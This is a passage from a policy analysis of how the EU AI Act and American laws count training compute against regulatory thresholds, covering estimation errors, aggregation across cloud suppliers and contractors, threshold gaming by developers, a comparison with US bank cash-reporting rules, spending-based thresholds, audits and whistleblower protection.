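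The department cited this problem as a reason for low thresholds. In its example, 50 American sellers each give genomic data about 99 people to the same buyer, who ends up with data about nearly 5,000. Higher thresholds would multiply that total. A similar gap would arise if each cloud provider reported only above a fixed amount.

| Rule | What counts together | Suppliers added? | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
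| EU compute threshold | Compute for one model | Yes, by the provider | The model's whole life |
| EU summary, size ranges | All training data of one type | Yes, by the provider | Up to the latest update |
| EU summary, 3% cut-off | One public dataset | No | Up to the latest update |
| Bulk data rule | Transfers between one seller and one buyer | No | Preceding 12 months |

If the compute laws added up contributions in the same way as the bulk data rule, each cloud provider would count only its own sales to a customer, and nobody would have to report the run in the earlier example, which was split between two clouds and the developer's own cluster. A 12-month window would also work badly for models, because a developer could train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP in one year and the same amount in the next without passing the EU threshold, even though the model would keep what it had learned in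 the first year.

The bulk data rule, for good reason, does not require the buyer to add up its purchases. Only the buyer knows everything it has bought, but the United States distrusts the buyer, which is often beyond the reach of American courts. A developer subject to the EU's AI Act must account for its own model and can be fined for a false figure, so the EU can require it to add up its suppliers' contributions.

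## How exact are the counts, and what happens near the line?

The invented company's total of 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP is only 4 per cent above the EU threshold. Because it used a rented cloud and a contractor, the company is unlikely to know its total that precisely. The European Commission accepts an error of up to 30 per cent, so two honest developers with identical models could reach opposite conclusions about whether they have to report.

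### Two calculations from the guidelines

The Commission's annex estimates the training compute of eight unnamed models. One is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, which its developer trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The design formula gives:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

For another language model, the Commission starts from 370,000 hours of work on Nvidia H100 chips. It uses a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and assumes 50 per cent utilisation. With the hours converted to seconds, the machine formula gives:

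(370,000 × 3,600) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The Commission gives 6.5 × 10^23, probably because of a rounding mistake. The assumed utilisation affects the result much more. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the group fills gaps in its database of models, gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical for large training runs. At 30 per cent, the same chip-hours come to about 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

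### Where the errors come from

A developer can measure utilisation for training it runs itself, but for a contractor's work it has to accept the contractor's figure or assume one. If it assumes 40 per cent and the true utilisation is between 30 and 50 per cent, the true compute differs from the estimate by at most a quarter of the estimate. Erben and colleagues reported a wider range of 20 to 60 per cent, over which the difference can reach half the estimate.

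Errors can be much larger for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Epoch AI counts only the parameters used per token in the design formula. The Commission's version counts all parameters because it is meant for dense models, which use all of them for every token. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, so the Commission's version would overstate its compute by a factor of about 18.

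| Method | Assumption | Estimate for V3 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Design formula | 37 billion parameters per token | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Design formula | All 671 billion parameters | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| Machine formula | 16-bit peak speed, 40% utilisation | 4.0 × 10^24 |
| Machine formula | 8-bit peak speed, 40% utilisation | 7.9 × 10^24 |

DeepSeek's published chip-hours rule out the figure of 6.0 × 10^25, because the chips would have had to run at six times their 16-bit peak to reach it. So comparing the two methods is a useful check whenever a developer has the figures for both.

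The last two rows differ because the chips' peak speed is about twice as high with 8-bit numbers. If the estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 is right, DeepSeek's chips reached about 33 per cent of their 16-bit peak, or 17 per cent of their 8-bit peak. A developer that combines the 8-bit peak with a utilisation figure measured against the 16-bit peak will roughly double its total. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a small medical model whose unreported number format could change the estimate by a factor of four.

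The design formula also leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones in the same passage. As a fraction of the work the formula counts, this is roughly the passage length divided by 12 times the model's width (the number of values that represent each token inside the model). With a width of 12,000, it adds 6 per cent for passages of 8,000 tokens and 89 per cent for passages of 128,000. In a footnote, the Commission compares the passage length with the number of parameters, although the scaling-law paper it cites uses the width. Any modern language model has far more parameters than its passages have tokens, so a developer can't tell from the Commission's comparison when the missing work becomes significant. Developers usually train on very long passages for only a small part of a run, but reasoning models often write long ones during reinforcement learning.

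Reinforcement learning also complicates the count, because the developer may not train on every attempt (or "rollout") that the model generates. Suppose the invented company's 100-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens of attempts, and the company trains on the most useful fifth. Generating the attempts takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP and the training takes 1.2 × 10^23. If the company applies the design formula only to the text it trained on, it leaves out more than 60 per cent of the compute. The Commission counts discarded synthetic data, so its rule probably covers the discarded attempts too. The machine formula can overcount here, because chips usually reach a lower utilisation when generating text than when training.

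After a hardware failure, the developer returns to the last saved copy of the model and repeats the steps since then. The chip-hours include the lost work, whereas the design formula counts each token once. The annex doesn't mention restarts, but its general rule is to count what contributed to the model's capabilities, which suggests leaving out the lost steps. Meta reported 466 interruptions in 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model, but more than 90 per cent of the time went into effective training. For a well-run project, the error from including lost work is probably below 10 per cent.

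Estimates based on price are much rougher. Epoch AI put Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, using the known cost of training and the prices of Scaleway, a cloud company. If Mistral paid 15 per cent more per chip-hour than Epoch assumed, the same budget covered only 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", from which Epoch could only place the model between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. A developer that knows only what it paid a supplier faces the same problem, and also has to guess the supplier's profit.

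### What the 30 per cent margin allows

The Commission measures the error margin as a share of the reported estimate, so the true total can be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3 times that estimate.

| Reported estimate (FLOP) | Lowest true total allowed | Highest true total allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 7.7 × 10^24 | 5.4 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 1.0 × 10^25 | 7.0 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 1.4 × 10^25 | 9.8 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 |

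If a model actually took 10^25 FLOP, estimates of 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 are both acceptable, although the second is almost twice the first. A developer with the lower estimate only has to keep monitoring its compute, while one with the higher estimate has to notify the Commission.

The margin doesn't raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25. A provider has to use its best judgement, so the invented company can't subtract 30 per cent from an estimate it believes is accurate.

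The guidelines are less clear about an estimate just below the threshold. A provider may have to notify if it can foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold, but the instructions that follow depend only on whether the estimate meets it. If a developer's estimate is 9.8 × 10^24 with an uncertainty of 10 per cent, the model has a substantial chance of being above the threshold. The developer may have to notify under the "reasonably likely" wording, but under the instructions it only has to keep monitoring.

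The notice gives only two significant figures, so the invented company would report 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission would need the description of the method to see how close to the threshold the company thinks it is.

### How suppliers' errors combine

Suppose the invented company's figures have the following typical errors (standard deviations). The contractor's figure is the least certain because the contractor kept poor records of the text it generated.

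| Contribution | Estimate (10^24 FLOP) | Typical error (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Own cluster | 6.0 | 0.3 (5%) |
| Rented cloud | 2.4 | 0.24 (10%) |
| Contractor's text | 2.0 | 1.0 (50%) |
| Total, if the errors are independent | 10.4 | 1.1 (10%) |
| Total, if they all go the same way | 10.4 | 1.5 (15%) |

When errors are independent, an overestimate from one supplier tends to offset an underestimate from another. The combined error is the square root of the sum of the squares, √(0.3² + 0.24² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.1. Almost all of it comes from the contractor, so measuring the company's own cluster more precisely would barely reduce it.

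The total is probably well within the 30 per cent margin, but the company can't be sure it has crossed the threshold. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the chance that the true total is above 10^25 is about 65 per cent.

A shared bias makes more difference when there are many suppliers. In the earlier example, each of the developer's 12 suppliers contributed 5 × 10^23 FLOP to a total of 1.2 × 10^25. If each supplier's figure has an independent error of 50 per cent, their combined error is only about 7 per cent of the total. But if all 12 count only the text they delivered and leave out an equal amount they discarded, the true total is 1.8 × 10^25, 50 per cent more than the estimate.

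The developer can cause such a bias itself by using the same assumption for every supplier, such as one utilisation figure or one guess about how much text was discarded. Adding more suppliers won't average this bias out, so the developer would do better to check the assumption against one supplier's detailed records.

### Which models are near the thresholds?

Outsiders have much less information. In its latest available count, from mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with an estimated 10^25 FLOP or more. It thought another 22 were probably below that level but couldn't confidently rule them out. Of the 33 estimates, Epoch classed nine as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative.

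Six of the 33 models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so an error within the Commission's margin could put any of them below the threshold. The developer of one of them, Inflection-2.5, said it used 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch entered 1.0 × 10^25 instead, reasoning that the model must have taken at least as much compute as its predecessor because it scored better on a range of tests.

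Only two models in the count have estimates above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

When a developer publishes too little for either formula, Epoch often infers compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models with known compute, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which took 7.9 × 10^24, and 2.0 × 10^25 for Llama 3 70B, which took 6.3 × 10^24. Both estimates were above the EU threshold, although the actual figures were below it.

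Epoch's database gives even wider ranges, which are meant to contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. They extend a factor of 3 in either direction for entries marked "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". The AI Office could use such estimates to decide which companies to question, but they wouldn't prove that a provider near the threshold should have notified the Office.

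A company's latest model may also take less compute to train than the one before. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it had focused more on reinforcement learning on a smaller base model. Epoch's mid-2025 estimate for GPT-4.5, based on the model's benchmark scores, is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. An error of a factor of 2.2 in either direction gives a range of 2.9 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26, so GPT-4.5 was almost certainly above the EU threshold but may or may not have passed the American one.

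### Forecasts and the actual counts

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025), Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed each threshold. Epoch AI published *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* a month later.

| Forecast | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
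| Epoch AI, by 2026 | – | 10 |
| Epoch AI, start of 2027 | – | About 30 (10 to 80) |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90 per cent intervals, while Epoch's covers a pessimistic and an optimistic scenario for AI investment.

Epoch's mid-2025 count of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP had already reached the low end of Kumar and Manning's range for the end of that year. Its count of two models above 10^26 was still below their range for that threshold, and Epoch doesn't seem to have published a newer count. In 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring said that only a handful of models exceed 10^26, which suggests that both forecasts for that threshold may be too high. But the firm's remark isn't a count, and some developers may have crossed the threshold without disclosing it.

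Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020–2023, and their ranges contained every observed count. This is a weak test because they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023. They assumed that the compute available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and that 40 per cent of it would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026. If developers use a larger share for experiments or for serving customers, fewer models will cross the thresholds.

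One part of the growth assumption seems about right. The assumption relied mainly on an earlier analysis in which the world's stock of AI computing power grows by a factor of 2.25 each year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run. They forecast that 14 to 16 new models a year would come within a factor of ten of that run, with little change through 2028. Such a threshold would keep the number of reports steady, but developers and regulators would have to agree on the size of the largest run, which is often known only from outside estimates.

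### Whether to notify

A company that fails to notify when it should risks a fine and backdated duties. If it notifies unnecessarily, it may take on the full set of duties for a model that wasn't presumed risky under the Act. A company that doesn't notify is still subject to supervision, because the AI Office's powers cover general-purpose models of every class (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

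A provider can dispute the classification, which makes early notice less burdensome, but it often has to do so before it has a finished model to test. The Commission strongly advises providers to supplement benchmark forecasts with a description of anything else that affects capability, such as the model's design, training data and expected use of tools. The provider's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

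The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP should have an easier case than one at 5 × 10^25. A model at 1.1 × 10^25 may well be less capable than the most advanced ones, since Grok 4 took about 45 times as much compute. The difference in compute isn't proof, though, because an unusually efficient developer might match the most advanced models with much less.

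If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it first sends the provider a draft decision and gives it a chance to respond. If the Commission accepts them, the extra duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or it discovers that its information was seriously incomplete or wrong. The Commission can also designate the model later.

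One more notice probably adds little work for a large developer that already has models with systemic risk, since it has the staff and procedures. A start-up has more reason to hesitate. It may help that the Commission has promised particular consideration for companies that had no such model on the market before August 2025 and expect difficulty complying. If a start-up's best estimate is slightly above 10^25, it still seems safer to notify and dispute the classification at the same time than to rely on the estimate being too high.

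### Late, missing and disputed notices

No late, missing or disputed compute notice seems to have become public. The Commission expected the first notices, including those for models still in training, by 16 August 2025, two weeks after the duties began. A company that was late but complied before enforcement began in August 2026 may have faced no penalty.

No disputes are publicly known, but some may have stayed private because the Commission keeps providers' confidential information secret and has not published its list of models with systemic risk. According to Mondaq, the power behind the AI Office's August 2026 requests also covers providers' technical documentation, so the office could still discover an unreported total by asking for those records.

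Outsiders can check for missing training-content summaries because providers have to publish them. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. It noted that OpenAI might not need a separate summary if Sol was built on Luna and wasn't different enough to count as a new model. The same question could arise for compute notices, since the Commission treats a provider's later work on a model as part of that model. But outsiders can't see whether OpenAI filed one notice, two or none.

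## What does each design miss, over-report or invite developers to game?

Suppose a developer trains a model on two rented clouds and its own cluster. It uses 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP on cloud A, 3.5 × 10^25 on cloud B and 1.5 × 10^25 on its own cluster. A contractor uses another 1.0 × 10^25 to generate private training text. The total is 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, 5 per cent above the American threshold of 10^26.

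| Counting rule | Amount that counts (FLOP) | Threshold (FLOP) | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer adds up everything | 1.05 × 10^26 | 10^26 | One |
| The developer adds up training only | 9.5 × 10^25 | 10^26 | None |
| Each participant counts only its own share | 4.5 × 10^25 at most | 10^26 | None |
| Each cloud reports its large customers | 4.5 × 10^25 and 3.5 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | Two |
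| The developer leaves out shares below 5 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^26 | 10^26 | One |
| The same, but three firms divide the contractor's work equally | 9.5 × 10^25 | 10^26 | None |

The first rule is close to the European Commission's cumulative count. A developer in California could argue for the second, because SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data. The third is what happens when a law makes nobody responsible for calculating the total. No AI reporting law seems to have adopted the remaining rules.

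In the EU, where the threshold is 10^25 operations, none of this would matter for a project of this size, because the developer's own cluster alone exceeded the threshold.

### How large a model could each rule miss?

Missing this model would do little harm. A model trained with 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP is hardly different from one trained with 9.5 × 10^25, and few developers can estimate their total to within 5 per cent. The more important question is how far a model could exceed the threshold without anyone having to report it.

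A count of training alone can miss any amount of other compute. If the contractor had used 10^26 FLOP to generate and select text, the total would be 1.95 × 10^26 FLOP, but the developer would still count only 9.5 × 10^25. If each participant counts only its own share, four participants just below the threshold could together use almost 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

The rule for clouds has a lower threshold but applies to fewer machines. Two clouds could each supply just under 3 × 10^25 without reporting. A developer that owned all its chips would never appear in a cloud's report, however large its model.

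The exemption for small shares also sets no limit on the total a developer can leave out, unless the law caps it. With a cap of 1 per cent of the threshold, the developer would have to count the three firms' shares, which would put the project above 10^26 again.

Casper and colleagues think narrow counting invites gaming, because developers can assign work to any excluded category. They would even count multiplications by zero, which some training methods produce in large numbers. These are unnecessary in theory, but the chips perform them, and the methods that produce them often improve the model.

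In distillation, excluding the compute used to train the teacher model can affect the count more than any division of work among suppliers. If the contractor's text came from a teacher that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, adding that figure would bring even the training-only count to 1.45 × 10^26. An article in Lawfare suggests that California may need to count a teacher's compute for this reason, but notes that tracing it may be difficult.

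### Reports that a regulator doesn't need

The two cloud reports describe one model. A regulator that matched them by customer name would count only 8.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below 10^26, so the regulator would still have to ask the developer for the rest.

Some cloud reports would concern companies that were only running finished models. Others would concern several smaller models, such as three that a company trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP each.

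Adding up everything can also produce reports of limited use. Suppose the contractor sells the same text to five developers, each of which does 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP of training. Adding the contractor's 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP puts all five over the threshold. Each total is correct, since each model learned from all of the text, but the regulator receives five reports because of work the contractor did once.

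### How American banks count cash

Researchers who propose know-your-customer checks for cloud providers model them on banking. American banks have long had to report to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) any cash transactions that total more than $10,000 in a day. In *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, assesses how well this requirement works.

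Since 1987, banks have had to add up related transactions. If a bank knows that several deposits in one business day are by or for the same person, and they total more than $10,000, it must treat them as a single transaction. The same rule applies to withdrawals. The total includes transactions at all the bank's branches and cash machines.

Someone who deposits $6,000 at one branch and $5,000 at another therefore triggers a report if the bank links the two deposits. If the $5,000 goes to a different bank, neither has to report. The same gap exists when two cloud providers each count only their own sales.

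Congress dealt with this gap in 1986 by making it a federal crime for customers to break up cash transactions to avoid a report, whether at one bank or several, and even if the money is legal. The usual maximum sentence is five years in prison. Banks must also file a suspicious activity report if a customer seems to be splitting transactions.

The offence depends on the customer's purpose, which has led to disputes in court. In a 1994 Supreme Court case, a gambler who owed money to a casino had used cash to buy cheques from several banks, each for less than $10,000. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew that splitting the purchases was illegal, not just that he wanted to avoid the reports. Congress removed this requirement later that year.

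### Too many reports, and why banks file them

Financial institutions filed about 167 million cash reports in the fiscal years 2014 to 2023. Over that period, law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4 per cent of them through FinCEN's online portal. Some agencies also download the reports into their own systems. Counting the available records from those systems as well, GAO found that agencies opened less than 3 per cent of the ten years' reports during 2023.

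This suggests that a much smaller number of reports might be almost as useful, though the other reports still have some value. Nearly all the agencies with direct access told GAO that they used cash reports and considered them important, and nobody can know in advance which report an investigator will need.

The volume is high partly because the Treasury set the threshold at $10,000 in 1972 and has not adjusted it for inflation. Adjustment would have brought it to about $72,880 by 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90 per cent fewer reports every year since 2014. In an earlier review, GAO cited a FinCEN analysis in which doubling the threshold would have cut the number of reports by 65 per cent in 2018.

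A fixed compute threshold can go out of date much faster than the cash threshold. Inflation took about half a century to reduce the cash threshold's value by a factor of 7.3. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, training compute for the most advanced systems doubles roughly every six months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 7.3 in about 17 months.

Banks also file many reports that they could lawfully avoid. GAO testified in 1994 that 30 to 40 per cent of reports concerned routine deposits by large businesses. Banks could already exempt some of these customers, but most were reluctant because they found the procedure confusing and worried about liability. The Treasury introduced new exemptions in 1997 and 1998, yet GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2008) still counted more than 15 million reports filed in 2006.

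By 2024 little had changed. Representatives of large and regional banks told GAO that using an exemption took more time, cost more and carried more compliance risk than filing the report. Many smaller banks said that few of their customers qualified. One exemption requires a business to earn no more than half its revenue from listed activities such as gaming or selling cars, and banks find this share hard to monitor. The executive order's test for "primarily" biological data would have been similarly hard to apply to a model trained on mixed data.

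Defensive filing is when a cautious institution files a report because it could be penalized for mistakenly omitting one but not for filing an unnecessary one. An exemption for small shares of compute could lead to similar behavior. If a developer had to document why it left out each supplier, it might find it easier to count them all, so the exemption would save less work than its supporters expect.

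A bank that must add up a customer's cash transactions can't tell at noon whether the customer will bring in more cash at four o'clock. One large bank therefore collects identifying details from $500 upwards, although most of those transactions never lead to a report. Three others read the rules differently and collect nothing below $10,000. Another large bank described reports that named more than 750 people and businesses. Investigators told GAO that such reports can combine unrelated transactions and make it harder to trace the money. A single compute total has a similar weakness, which itemised reports would avoid.

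### Where the comparison with banks fails

AI rules would produce far fewer reports, since forecasts put the number of models above the thresholds in the hundreds, not the millions. A regulator could read every notice from a developer, so a few unnecessary ones would do little harm. Defensive filing is a greater danger if cloud providers have to report, because they have many more customers than there are developers of large models.

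Banks also know exactly how much cash a customer has brought in, whereas a cloud provider has to estimate how many operations a customer has run. A cash total covers only one day, but a developer may work on a model for years, so a cloud provider would have to keep adding up the same customer's work for much longer.

Banks report on their customers because money launderers won't report themselves. The developers of large models are few and mostly well known, so AI rules have less reason to start with cloud providers, although the providers' records are still useful for checking what developers report.

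Splitting compute across suppliers is also harder to interpret than splitting payments. A customer who buys ten cheques for $9,900 each has few innocent explanations, but a developer may use two clouds because neither has enough chips or because the second is cheaper. An investigator would therefore learn very little about a developer's motives from finding that it had trained a model on several clouds.

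### Designating a model below the threshold

The European Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold, so the EU has a remedy even when some of the model's compute goes uncounted.

Suppose the project were a tenth of the size, and publishing the contractor's text lowered its EU count from 1.05 × 10^25 to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission could still designate the model, but only for its capabilities or market impact, regardless of why the developer published the text.

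That seems the right test for a law about risk. The Commission can leave a weak model just below the threshold undesignated, whatever its developer intended, and can designate a strong one however careful the developer's accounting. But it first has to find the model and gather evidence about it, which requires expert staff and may take months. Since designation doesn't backdate the extra duties, a developer that uses an exclusion to stay below the threshold gains time, even if the Commission eventually designates the model.

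Designation also makes the law less predictable for honest companies. A developer well below 10^25 FLOP can't be sure it will stay free of the extra duties. Once designated, it can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give "objective, detailed and new reasons". If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

The American state laws have no such procedure. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks.

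A law that applies once someone finds a dangerous capability gives developers a reason not to look for one. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes this objection to triggers based on dangerous properties. The objection is weaker in the EU, where the AI Office can evaluate models itself and the compute threshold covers most of the largest models anyway. A law based only on capabilities would depend much more on the developer's own tests.

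### A clause against splitting

A legislature could copy the banking offence and prohibit developers from dividing work on a model to stay below a threshold. The American rule on bulk personal data already prohibits this kind of evasion. The AI reporting laws don't appear to contain a comparable offence, although New York and Illinois can treat several companies "acting in concert" as one developer.

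Under a test of purpose, whether the developer in the last row of the table has to report depends on why it hired three firms. If no single firm could finish on time, their shares remain exempt and it doesn't have to report. If its emails show that it hired three because of the exemption, the shares count and it must report. This seems odd for a law meant to tell the authorities about models, since the model and the compute are the same in both cases.

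Purpose is also hard to prove. Investigators would need internal messages or witnesses, and a company that took legal advice would write little down. Companies with ordinary reasons for using several suppliers might keep records of those reasons in case they are investigated.

A clause that does not depend on the developer's intent would avoid this problem. For example, a law could treat all text that contractors generate for one model as a single contribution when applying the exemption. The three firms' shares would then count together as 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. A legislature could still reserve fines for companies that deliberately gave false figures.

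The objective version needs a clear definition of a single contribution. If one firm writes questions, another answers them and a third grades the answers, developers will want to know whether this is one contribution or three. They don't face this question under the EU rules, which have no exemption for small shares.

A clause against splitting would not change the second row of the table. If the law counts only training, the contractor's text is outside the total even when one firm openly generates all of it. Such a clause also would not cover independent companies that each stay below the EU's one-third threshold for modifiers.

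### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan want to avoid most of these problems by regulating companies instead of models. Under their sample wording, a law would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The amount is only an example, and lawmakers could also count only spending on compute or combine several tests.

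Their case is partly that compute will be hard to define. Suppose a developer uses a model above the threshold to discover a better model design, then uses that design to train a new model with far less compute. They ask whether the new model should be covered because of its origin, and whether it matters if people made part of the discovery. Models that keep learning after release raise a related problem, since their "training compute" might include all the compute used to run them.

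States may answer these questions differently, so the same model could be above the threshold in one state and below it in another. Developers would have a reason to keep models just below each threshold. Regulators would have to investigate training practices, which Ball and Ramakrishnan think would bring no matching gain in safety.

They also think compute thresholds already miss capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding, and they consider it almost certain that its training took less than 10^26 operations. A developer might also run dozens of such models together. Some risks, such as the theft of a valuable training method or sabotage by an employee, don't come from any single model.

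A spending test is simple to apply to the project at the start of this section. The developer's accounts include its payments to both clouds and the contractor, along with the cost of its own cluster. Splitting the contractor's work among three firms doesn't change the total, and the developer doesn't need to know how many parameters the contractor's model has.

But at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the project's 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP would cost about $74 million, so the law would cover the developer only if it also spent a great deal on other AI work. A company that spent $500 million in a year, all of it on one training run, could reach about 7 × 10^26 FLOP and still not be covered.

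A lower figure would reduce this gap. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that would cover any entity that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. The project easily passes the $5 million threshold, and the developer would need only about $26 million more in spending to reach the $100 million one.

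Companies could divide spending as well as compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider whether a developer might split its research budget among several legal entities, and reply that courts already know how to deal with this. In some cases courts hold owners responsible for a company's obligations, labour law can treat connected businesses as one employer, and banking regulators look at who controls whom. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms at the frontier, so a sham division should be easy to spot. Their argument is convincing for subsidiaries of one parent, but less so for two independent companies that each spend $600 million on a joint model.

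Their spending test also needs its own definitions. The sample wording covers work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing broadly capable models, so whether it covers work on specialised models is open to dispute. If a company builds a data centre and uses half of it for training and half for serving customers, it has to decide how much of the cost counts as research. Accountants routinely make such allocations, though, whereas there is little established practice for counting compute.

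### Replies and earlier objections

No one seems to have published a direct reply to Ball and Ramakrishnan, but two documents had objected to company-level thresholds earlier in 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), from a working group on frontier models, warned that such thresholds could cover huge companies in other industries that are only exploring AI. A test based on a property of the whole company may not separate its AI work from the rest of its business. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) preferred compute thresholds for the time being, combined with other measures.

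The California report's objection applies more strongly to revenue tests than to Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample, because a supermarket chain may have $50 billion in revenue but won't spend $1 billion on developing general-purpose models. The report also recommends against using compute by itself, though it describes compute as perhaps the most attractive of the cost-based measures.

The investment firm a16z argues in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* that thresholds based on compute or training cost fail to separate small companies from large ones, because both are trying to build successful models. The firm invests in start-ups, which would benefit from revenue-based thresholds, and it would prefer governments to regulate the use of AI rather than its development.

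*More on SB 53* criticises California's $500 million revenue test. The revenue doesn't have to come from AI, and economists generally dislike rules that impose different costs on companies doing the same thing. The test also creates a cliff, because a frontier developer with $499 million in revenue doesn't need a safety framework but one with a few million more does.

Ball and Ramakrishnan see a more serious weakness in their own approach. If models well behind the frontier become able to help people make biological weapons, a law that covers only the biggest spenders will miss many of the developers whose models pose this risk. They think company-based rules would still be necessary then, but they admit they have no very good answer for the developers those rules would miss.

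They also suggest a hybrid as a possible intermediate step, in which training one model above 10^26 operations brings the whole company under the law. SB 53, which California adopted a few months later, has roughly this form. Under this design, the wording of the compute count matters most for a developer's first large model. If that model comes to 9.5 × 10^25 operations, the developer stays outside the law altogether. A developer that already has a model above the threshold is a frontier developer anyway, and keeping its next model below 10^26 mainly spares it a transparency report on that model.

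Casper and colleagues also note that policymakers may prefer to regulate developers or families of models, because two versions of one base model often behave alike and separate duties for each would be redundant. They leave open how such a rule would work.

### Audits

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to check reported compute or detect runs that developers had not disclosed.

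An auditor could check much of the project with ordinary business records. The cloud providers' invoices would show the chip-hours, the developer's own logs would cover its cluster, and its payment records would identify the contractor. At 2024 prices, the contractor's compute cost about $7 million. If three firms had shared the work, each would have received at least $2.3 million for compute, and the auditor could ask all three what they had produced.

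Financial auditors set a level below which an error or omission is unlikely to matter, but they also have to consider whether several small ones matter together. If the level were 5 per cent of the project's cost, or about $3.7 million, each of the three payments would be below it but their sum would not. A compute auditor who worked in the same way would notice when shares that are each small enough to be exempt add up to an amount that matters.

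The annual audits that Illinois will require cover only developers above the compute threshold, so they won't catch a developer that fails to report because it undercounted. If a company counts 9.5 × 10^25 operations, no independent auditor checks whether it should have counted 1.05 × 10^26. To check such counts, a law would have to require audits above a lower threshold, such as 5 × 10^25 operations, or above a certain level of spending.

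To decide who needs an audit, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This would cover an efficient model regardless of how much compute it used, but it requires test results, and a model's position changes whenever a competitor releases a better one. The paper notes that regulations more commonly use compute, revenue or spending.

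Audits cost money, and they would show the auditor how a developer trains its models and which suppliers it uses. Casper and colleagues list the security of such information as one drawback of detailed accounting. CSET notes that the lack of a common accounting standard also makes compute harder to audit.

### Whistleblowers

Employees may know things that invoices don't show, such as why a developer hired three firms when one would have been enough. They can also tell a regulator about a model before its release, when outsiders have no benchmark results to examine.

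Protection that covers only reports of illegal conduct would be of limited use here. If the law counts training alone, a developer that leaves out the contractor's text still complies. An employee who tells the state that the model really took 1.05 × 10^26 operations is reporting a gap in the law rather than a violation. In *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, Bullock, Arnold and Bernardo recommend protecting people who disclose risks to public safety even when no one has broken a law, regulation or company policy. They note that California already protected disclosures about companies that break the law.

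Their wording would still leave some doubt about whether a report that concerned only a compute total would be protected. A model 5 per cent above a threshold isn't a public danger for that reason alone, so the employee might also need evidence of a risk. A legislature that wanted such reports could protect employees who tell the regulator how a developer calculated its compute total.

Bullock and colleagues also want a clear reporting process or hotline, so that someone acts on what whistleblowers disclose. But officials have to investigate mistaken or malicious reports, and a developer's trade secrets may reach more people than necessary. A confidential channel to one agency limits that exposure better than disclosure to the press.

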